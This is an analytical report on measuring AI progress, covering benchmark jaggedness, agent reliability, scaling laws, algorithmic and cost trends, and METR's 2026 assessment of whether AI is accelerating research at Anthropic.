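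**Persuasion and writing.** The results of a persuasion experiment depend on the audience and topic as well as the model, so measuring the rate of improvement would mean repeating the same experiment with each new generation of models. For writing, there are only scattered results from different tests, such as GPT-4's essay exams and GPT-5's marks in the ten-ability assessment, and these don't show how fast models have improved.

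### The jagged frontier

People who study AI call its abilities "jagged" because a model can excel at one task and fail at another that people find no harder. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

In 2023, GPT-4 passed the bar exam but did poorly on GAIA, a set of questions that are simple for people but need several steps and tools. Margondai and colleagues report that people scored 92% on GAIA and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. How agents compare with people also depends on the time allowed. In a comparison that the AI Index published in 2025, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts on machine-learning research tasks when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. The same article describes a simulated vending-machine business in which every model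 tested had some runs where it got stuck in a loop of errors and never recovered.

Jaggedness is a comparison with people, so it covers tasks that models do better than people as well as tasks they do worse. Epoch AI points out that models can quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read.

Gaps on particular tests have closed fast. Scores on GAIA have climbed substantially since 2023, and scores on OSWorld's short tasks went from well below the human baseline to above it in little more than a year. Scores on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster in 2026. The gaps between whole fields seem more persistent. Computer use seems to be proportionally as far behind software as it was in 2025, and driving was falling further behind when METR measured it.

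### Average success and consistency

A jagged profile can also exist within one task, if an agent succeeds on Monday and fails on the same job on Tuesday. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure this separately from average success. They ran each task several times and calculated the consistency of the outcomes as the average, over all tasks, of

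(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs on a task that succeed. Imagine two agents that both succeed in half of all their runs. One always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so every task scores 1, and so does the agent. The other succeeds half the time on every task and scores 0.

Their overall reliability score also covers whether an agent takes similar steps at a similar cost each time, still works despite faulty tools and reworded instructions, and can predict its own failures. The researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks. Across 24 months of releases, accuracy clearly improved, but reliability improved only a little. Models from all the leading developers had similar results.

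The consistency formula somewhat weakens this finding. It counts an agent that always fails as perfectly consistent, so a model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time sees its consistency score fall from 1 to 0, even though it has improved. The score returns to 1 only as the success rate approaches 100%. Slow gains in consistency are therefore partly to be expected from models that have only partly learned many tasks. Such models are still unreliable for people who depend on them, though.

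Models now succeed consistently on some tasks. In AISI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. If its true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so. But AISI tested one network under one set of conditions, while Rabanser and colleagues also varied the instructions and broke the tools.

### Do weak spots fall in turn?

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2022 that people should not read much into any one failure, because the next model usually corrects it. His evidence in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* came from two lists of mistakes that the critic Gary Marcus had published. In one prompt, a third trophy was added to two on a table, and GPT-2 completed the total as five. Alexander gave a later version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and it got five to seven right, depending on how strictly the answers are marked.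 On six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, the later version got 4.5 by his marking. He also tried similar prompts of his own, in case OpenAI had patched the famous ones.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both lists contained only failures, and a test made only of failures can show gains even when the model hasn't changed. Alexander also accepts that fixing every example wouldn't prove Marcus wrong about what these systems lack. But Alexander's prediction has held up well on larger tests that he couldn't have known about, including the ARC-AGI series and the original OSWorld.

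A rival explanation is that weak spots get fixed mainly where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and hacking, because reinforcement learning works best there. That would fit the weak judgement METR found in November 2026 and the poor papers that agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues.

Automatic checking can't be the full explanation, however. Programs check almost nine-tenths of the score in *OSWorld 2.0*, yet the best agent still failed four out of five tasks. A program could also mark the answers in ARC-AGI-1, yet that benchmark lasted six years. A checkable task seems to give developers a way to improve their models, but they still need time, data and a reason to work on it.

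The two explanations lead to different predictions about the weak spots of 2026. Both imply that scores on OSWorld 2.0 should rise, because it is easy to mark. They differ on tasks that need a human judge, such as METR's task of designing a useful AI evaluation, which all the models failed. If models master that task about as quickly as they master long computer tasks, Alexander's argument will have passed a harder test than Marcus's lists provided. If computer use improves and the designs stay useless, it will seem much more likely that the gains depend on what developers can check.

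## How much of the gain was bought with more computing power

A developer can raise a model's score by training it with more computing power, by finding a better training method, or by letting it compute for longer before it answers. The gains from each could end for different reasons. Bigger training runs need money, chips and electricity. Better methods need ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that researchers can find each idea only once and have already used some of the easiest. Computing for longer costs money every time someone asks a question.

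The cause of a jump also affects what to expect next. Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, was an unusually large step for Anthropic. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that Anthropic may have enlarged its training run by an unusual amount, which would have brought forward gains that were due later. METR has since found that compute growth did not cause Anthropic's recent speed-up, but Todd's general point still holds, because no company can keep taking unusually large steps.

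### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to its training compute. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. One common form is

*L* = *L*₀ + *A* / *F*ᵇ

Here *L* is the loss, *F* is training compute, and *A* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. *L*₀ is the loss that remains no matter how large the training run is, because text is partly unpredictable. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), *L*₀ is 1.9.

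Suppose a model has a loss of 2.9, the floor is 1.9, and *b* is 0.15. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the 1.0 above the floor by 10⁻⁰·¹⁵, or about 0.71, and leaves the floor unchanged.

| Training compute | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 2.61 | 7.4% |
| 100 | 2.40 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 2.25 | 10.5% |

Each step costs ten times as much as the last and reduces the loss by less. That looks like a recipe for stagnation, but a lower loss is not the same thing as a more useful model. Ho and colleagues compared training compute with ability on their combined scale and used a different formula:

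*C* = *k* ln *F* + *q*

*C* is the model's ability, *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *q* measures the quality of the training method. The estimate of *k* is 0.168, an average from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one method at several sizes. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 0.168 × 2.3, or 0.39 units, which is about 9 points on the ECI. Each further tenfold increase adds the same amount, even though it reduces loss by less than the one before. A small improvement in prediction can include the few tokens that decide whether a proof or a program is right.

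### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. For the wider group of notable models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites growth of 4.1-fold a year. If training compute grew from GPT-4's level in March 2023, a model from November 2026 would have about 180 times as much at the slower rate and about 370 times as much at the faster one.

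Nobody outside the companies can check where the real models fall, because the companies don't publish training compute for their leading models of 2026. Todd takes Mythos Preview's price, which is roughly five times higher, as a sign that the model is about five times larger. Price is weak evidence of size, since it also depends on the seller's profit margin.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals don't show how much either company spent on training any one model.

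### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed result. If this year's methods reach last year's score with a third of the training compute, progress was threefold. Published estimates range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year, largely because researchers choose different results to hold fixed.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) holds prediction error constant and estimates how far improved algorithms have reduced the computing power needed to reach it. The total gain is about 20,000-fold over nine years, or threefold a year. The transformer accounts for a sevenfold gain, or nearly two years of progress at that rate.

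Ho and colleagues fix the score on their capability scale. They estimate that better methods alone would have raised the frontier by 0.297 units a year with training compute held constant. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of

*e*^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. The range runs from 1 to 50, mostly because *k* is so uncertain. A low *k* means that extra compute achieves little, so better methods must explain more of the gain. The Llama 2 models give fourfold a year and the Llama 3.1 models twentyfold.

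The highest figures, 16-fold to 60-fold, come from a LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. They estimate how much less compute later developers need to match an ability that a leading model already has. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a follower can train its model on the leader's output, a technique called distillation. The follower's compute total then leaves out the compute used to train the leader's model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for a similar reason. When a commenter objected that the post's method was unreliable, the author agreed that nobody should be confident in the particular number and gave 20-fold as an overall estimate.

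The low estimate is therefore the best guide to progress in predicting text, and the high estimate is the best guide to how soon a smaller company might match today's leader. Neither measures how fast the most capable models will improve.

### Savings that depend on scale

These estimates usually assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption on small networks of 1.6 to 29 million parameters. They removed improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the network then needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference, and all of them together made less than a tenfold difference.

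The transformer was an exception. The LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a factor of 77.

They then reconstructed the gains up to 2023 and arrived at a total of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers contributed 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed 3.7-fold. Together, these two changes account for about 1,300-fold, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6.

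If this is right, measured efficiency can rise for years without a new discovery, because an old one yields larger gains as computing budgets grow. Measured efficiency would also stall if budgets stopped growing. The main weakness of the evidence is the extrapolation, since GPT-3 was about 6,000 times larger than the biggest transformer tested. The experiments also measured only text prediction and didn't cover the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models.

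### Dividing up the gain

The capability frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, and about 0.3 of that would have happened with constant training compute. The other 0.25 units, a little under half, came from larger training runs. Their range for the 0.3 figure is 0.1 to 0.5, so the share due to larger training runs could be anything from about a tenth to four-fifths.

Even the central figure probably understates the role of computing power. The calculation counts every gain that didn't come from training compute as the result of better methods, including gains from letting a model reason for longer. It also doesn't account for the possibility that some methods work well only at large scale. From these figures, my best estimate is that computing power accounts for more than half of the gain, but a good new measurement should take precedence over that estimate.

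### Computing at the moment of answering

Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum more than tripled its score on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, with no change to its training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* acknowledges that when a model can already solve a task with enough inference compute, adding more is often cheaper than adding reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also enables models to do new tasks, but largely by teaching them to use longer outputs well. Some of the gains from training therefore make each answer more expensive for users.

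In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by comparing models' scores with what it cost to run the tests. They looked at models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. On GPQA Diamond, these models' log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 with cost held constant. At those rates, a score of 50% would rise in a year to 79% and 66% respectively. On SWE-bench Verified and a mock school mathematics contest, more than four-fifths of the yearly gain remained after the same adjustment for cost.

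The GPQA result is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that spending caused half of the gain. Correcting for cost didn't change the trend among the seven models that set overall records on GPQA, but seven models are too few to separate the effects of time and spending.

### Cheaper answers and more expensive records

The cost of a completed task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. A task may not get cheaper when the token price falls, because a reasoning model may write many times more tokens than its predecessor.

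Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Progress* also accounts for the number of tokens used, and finds that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. About threefold of that came from better methods, and the rest from cheaper chips and stronger competition. The savings from chips and competition can reverse. Todd reports that the cost of renting computing power used to fall by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026.

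*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) estimates an even faster fall in cost across five benchmarks, 47% a quarter or 13-fold a year since 2023. In one example, repeated in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026), a model from OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question in January 2025. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004. That is a fall of about two-thirds every quarter, well above the average rate. The most striking examples probably beat the average because they come from the early part of the decline. Costs fell by 66% a quarter at first but by only 32% a quarter after two years, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish news report on the study.

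Over roughly the same period, the best results became more expensive. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run an early o3 on ARC-AGI at a high setting. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objects that costs have risen because models now complete longer tasks. By its estimate, a frontier model does a task at its 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that share hasn't risen. This is a good answer to the worry that AI labour will become unaffordable, but it doesn't apply to GPQA, whose questions have stayed the same length.

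*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a slower fall in prices. It tracks the list prices of models across the whole market, not just the cheapest one that reaches a given score. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year (interval 10% to 59%), which is less than a twofold annual drop, compared with Roodman's 13-fold. Even the cheapest of the more capable models became only 37% to 57% cheaper per token each year, so the choice of models can't fully explain the gap between the two estimates. The estimates also differ in the period, the scores they use and whether they count tokens.

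Zhu's figure depends on how far apart the models are on a capability scale. When Zhu dropped six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the annual fall in one version of the index shrank from 53% to 30%.

Zhu could not establish whether the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen at all. The token counts came from a single set of measurements in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month, and they covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch's data. Zhu therefore says the results cannot test Epoch's estimate. The 13-fold fall may well be right for short exam questions if the buyer always switches to the cheapest adequate model, but there is no comparable evidence for ordinary work.

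### One market, three correct claims

Suppose the best model scores 60% on a test and costs $1 a question. Suppose also that each year the cost of reaching any given score falls tenfold, while the cost of the best available score rises fivefold.

| Year | Cost of scoring 60% | Best score | Cost of the best score | Best score for $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | 60% | $1 | 60% |
| 2 | $0.10 | 80% | $5 | About 73% |
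| 3 | $0.01 | 90% | $25 | About 82% |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that the logarithm of the odds rises steadily with the logarithm of spending. In year 3, for example, a score of 80% costs $0.50 and a score of 90% costs $25, so a dollar buys a score slightly above 80%.

After two years, one person can correctly say that AI has become 100 times cheaper, another that the best AI has become 25 times more expensive, and a third that scores have risen by 30 points. Someone who still spends a dollar a question has gained 22 of those points, and the other 8 came from spending more.

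Two generations of models are therefore worth comparing at equal cost as well as by their best scores. The best scores show what is possible for a customer who can pay for it, while the equal-cost scores show how much performance has improved for the same money. Equal-cost comparisons need a published cost for each run, which Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues urge test makers to provide.

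## Has progress sped up?

Test scores suggest that AI's yearly gain in capability grew in 2024, at about the time reasoning models arrived. It may have grown again since late 2025, but the best evidence for that comes from inside one company, which has kept most of it secret. Even without acceleration, AI would have become far more capable if bigger training runs, better methods and longer reasoning had together produced the same gain every year since 2023.

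### How to test for acceleration

Whether progress appears to have sped up depends on the scale. METR's time horizons grow by doubling, so they belong on a logarithmic graph, where only an upward bend counts as acceleration. ECI scores can be plotted directly because they already behave roughly like a logarithm. At Epoch's original rate of about 5 points per doubling of the horizon, a steady gain of 15 points a year would make the horizon eight times longer every year.

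The apparent pace also depends on which models are included. A company that releases a model every month adds more points to the graph than one that releases every year, and many recent points can look like faster progress. The start date matters too, as the slow year after GPT-4 on the ECI showed.

A flexible curve will usually fit the known scores better than a straight line, whether or not progress has sped up. A more useful test is to fit each to only the earlier scores and see which better predicts the later ones.

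Suppose the best score on an index, measured every six months, has been 100, 105, 110, 115 and 125, and a researcher wants to predict the next one.

| Explanation | Fit to the first five scores | Predicted sixth score |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | Approximate | 129 |
| A one-off jump of 5 points, then the old rate | Perfect | 130 |
| A rate that has doubled | Perfect | 135 |

The jump and the doubled rate fit the known scores equally well but predict very different later scores. If the sixth score is 135, the doubled rate looks right. But real scores have errors of two or three points in either direction, so it takes several more scores to tell the two explanations apart.

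### Epoch's eight curves

Epoch AI ran this kind of test in April 2026 on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, *y* is the score, *t* is time in years, and the other values are chosen to fit the data.

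| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | A jump and a new rate |
| Line with at most one bend | – | The rate may change once |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | The rate rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
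| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)ᵖ, with *p* above 1 | The rate keeps rising, and *p* sets how fast |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*ᶜᵗ | The rising part of the score multiplies by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b* / (*t*₀ − *t*) | The score becomes infinite on a definite date |

Because Epoch had already taken the logarithm of METR's horizons, the exponential curve there means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

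For the ECI, Epoch fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from later scores. It then added one more score, refitted the curves, and repeated this until it had used all the data. Epoch had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in a value for every day between records so that frequent releases would not look like fast progress. The broad conclusions were the same for all four.

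Progress had clearly sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The approach that did best across all three gave reasoning models a separate trend, which started with a jump and then rose about two to three times as fast as the trend for other models. Several other upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. For the same reason, it is not yet possible to tell from the data whether progress has moved to a new, steady rate or will keep speeding up.

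This result involves some hindsight. When Epoch drew up the list, it already knew that reasoning models had arrived in late 2024 and had done well. Hiding the later scores keeps a curve from being tuned to them, but researchers can still choose a curve because of them. Still, the simpler upward-bending curves, which use no information about reasoning models, also beat the single line.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its scores best. Epoch suggests this may be because developers have not focused their training on WeirdML's conditions, which allow a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools. The series also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a real change could easily go undetected. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch warns that progress on work that is harder to check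 may not have sped up in the same way.

### How large was the change in 2024, and will it last?

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, which fitted a line with one bend, found that the best ECI score rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, but by 40% and from October 2024. Both measures therefore show a change in 2024, though its size and timing differ.

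April is also five months before OpenAI released o1. The fitting method may explain the gap. If scores jump in the autumn, a line that can bend but can't jump has to start climbing before then to reach them.

Small changes are even harder to detect as they happen. The Rosetta Stone paper by Ho and colleagues includes a method for detecting accelerations, but the method has a high false-alarm rate. Checking more often makes a false alarm more likely. If a detector raises a false alarm in 5% of months, and the errors are independent, someone who checks it every month for two years has a 71% chance of seeing at least one. A claim that AI has suddenly accelerated deserves little weight if it is based on one or two new models.

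A test's ceiling can also make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't. After Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, Understanding AI pointed out that nobody could tell whether the latest apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

Even a real acceleration may be temporary. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster pace to developers rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning. That spending started low, so it could temporarily grow much faster than the total budget. Once it makes up a large part of the budget, it can only grow as fast as the budget does, so the post expected progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's results since the post was published are the main reason to doubt that forecast.

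### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside study yet of whether a leading AI company's progress is speeding up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 staff and saw data on headcount, training compute, the efficiency of training methods and the test scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free.

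The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's wider judgement also draws on interviews and other internal data. METR believes Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The staff who worked on the project did not all agree.

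METR is confident that Anthropic did not start to increase its training compute faster, which would have been an obvious explanation for the steeper rise in the index. The company does use more compute every year, but steady growth in compute can explain only a steady rise.

METR attributes most of today's extra speed, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The 80% figure is a judgement that METR calls very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the reasoning METR was able to share, which was that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

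People still run the research. Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up their work by assisting them, with a few signs that it will soon contribute more on its own. METR saw no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or of compute for experiments, that was likely to block further progress within 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the project, so it has little confidence in that finding.

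### How far to trust the estimate

The size of the speed-up depends a good deal on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Even the lowest is an acceleration, though a 10% increase would be minor.

METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at anything else. However, METR notes that some growth rates have risen again recently, and that the index has sometimes understated growth in the models' practical effects.

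Outsiders can't check the work, which is its greatest weakness. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even people who had seen this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended the redactions because the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions still make the evidence harder to check. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

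Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and investors might welcome a report of rapid progress, which is a reason to be careful with the company's own claims. It is a weaker objection to METR's estimate, because faster progress also brings Anthropic closer to a safety threshold at which it must take costly precautions.

### The threshold of two years in one

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from compute or other inputs.

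The company's public statements moved towards this line over a few months. In its August risk report, it said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly be over two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The errors are too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "about two" would have been a better description for the public.

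METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models that existed in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It adds that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. In early November, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold. She may be right, but the published numbers don't quite show it. The policy compares today's pace with the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much, while METR's main ratio uses the average rate before October 2025. If that average includes a slow period, the pace could be 1.9 times the average and still well under twice the fastest rate.

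### Why the public frontier looked ordinary

As of September 2026, released models alone showed little sign that the pace of progress had doubled. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the best ECI score rose by about 16 points a year, compared with 14 on Epoch's trend line for reasoning models. Three differences help reconcile this with METR's result.

METR's assessment covered unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's speed-up figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's earlier technical document for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the unreleased models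 rule out the argument that there was a single step up at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace, though one could argue this from public models alone.

METR's speed-up of 1.9 also covers only Anthropic's models. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. A company that starts behind its rivals can improve quickly while it catches up, without raising the best available score. METR offers two other explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

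An industry's revenue growth can also speed up without any company growing faster. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and the combined growth rate rose largely because Anthropic had come to make up more of the total.

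The baselines also differ. Sixteen ECI points a year is 1.1 times the rate of Epoch's trend line for reasoning models, which starts in September 2024, after the earlier acceleration. It is about 1.6 times the average rate between GPT-4 and GPT-5. METR's baseline for Anthropic includes models from before reasoning models, so the choice of period may explain part of the gap between "twice as fast" and "close to trend".

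### A jump or a steeper line

Claude Mythos Preview was a large advance on Anthropic's earlier models, and a single big jump in the middle of a year can make that year's average slope look steep. dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's public graph to see how well other explanations fit (*dprkay's Shortform*).

METR estimates that the index now rises by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. dprkay instead fitted a trend that allowed for both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks later. A jump could therefore explain a good part of the apparent doubling, but some acceleration remained. These refits use only the points on a published graph, and dprkay accepts that the pattern might be noise.

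| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
| Technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, wider judgement | About 2 (1.3–3) |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63–1.69 |

The table shows a speed-up under nearly every way of analyzing the scores, but it gives no reason to prefer a figure of exactly two. The seven results are not independent, because they use much of the same data and all but one describe Anthropic.

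The change in Anthropic's index over the next year should help separate the explanations. The index should rise by about 15 points if Mythos was only a jump, about 25 if there was a jump and it also follows dprkay's steeper slope, and about 29 if it follows METR's line. A rise of 15 should be fairly easy to tell from the other two, but 25 and 29 will be hard to tell apart.

dprkay also raises a possible flaw in the index. Test makers write new benchmarks to suit the models of the day, and developers train models with current benchmarks in mind. Each reacts to the other, which might push scores towards a straight line whatever the underlying abilities are doing. If so, the index could hide an acceleration that is really there.

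### Staff estimates and shares of code

Anthropic's staff report far larger effects than the index shows. In informal polls on the company's internal chat in October, users of its best unreleased model put their productivity at an average of about 12 times what it would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. People can't observe how long a task would have taken without AI, and they may remember how quickly an agent wrote the code but forget the time they spent correcting it. Controlled trials have found that programmers can misjudge even whether AI makes them faster or slower. METR (2026) had made similar objections to an earlier Anthropic survey in its review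 of the company's February risk report, where it criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing.

The wording of the question makes a large difference. In another survey, by METR (2026), participants reported that AI had made them three times as fast at the median, but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. A person who makes ten charts in the time one used to take has not done ten times as much useful work, since most of the extra charts were not worth making before.

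Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, for a literal fourfold gain, Anthropic would have to value its AI tools as much as having every employee work four times as fast without them, including in meetings. Redwood thought it very unlikely that AI was helping that much.

The amount of code produced looks like a more objective measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that standard economic models imply coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

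The same eightfold increase in merged code could mean quite different increases in research output, depending on the assumptions. In a simplified case where output rises with the square root of the amount of code, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If half of the new code is padding that a person would have left out, useful code has increased only fourfold and output doubles. If output rises with the cube root of useful code instead, that fourfold increase multiplies output by about 1.6.

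The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker measure of speed. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in 2026 that AI generates half of the new code at Google. But even if AI wrote all the code instantly, a researcher who spends 40% of their time coding would become at most 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast, because the other 60% of their work would take as long as before.

OpenAI publishes a more useful measure, the share of its own research tasks that agents complete without help. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the estimated success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. The rate varied by type of task, with agents succeeding on 79% of those that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI says people remain central to its research.

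### Cotra's argument for a much larger effect

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have made the researchers there far more than twice as fast.

Progress comes from better methods and from larger training runs. Suppose each multiplies a model's effective compute by 5 a year, for a total of 25. Doubling the pace means squaring that factor, to 625. Training runs still contribute 5, because their growth hasn't sped up, so better methods must contribute 125 (5 × 5 × 5), which means they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because METR's findings are uncertain.

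Finding better methods in turn takes researchers' time and compute for experiments. In her simple model the two count equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(*labour* × *experiment compute*)

Making discoveries three times as fast with no extra compute for experiments takes nine times (3²) as much labour. Squaring her range of 2 to 3 gives 4 to 9.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help just to keep up the new pace. She therefore arrives at a figure of perhaps 10 today, which she notes is close to the staff's own estimate of 12.

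The argument gets the direction right, as long as researchers aren't the only input to progress. The size of its answer is less reliable, because every step magnifies any error in the starting figure. With the same equal shares, METR's lower figure of 1.3 gives 2.6 times as much labour after the first two steps, while its upper figure of 3 gives 25. Almost any poll result would fall within a range that wide, so the match with the staff's estimate adds little support.

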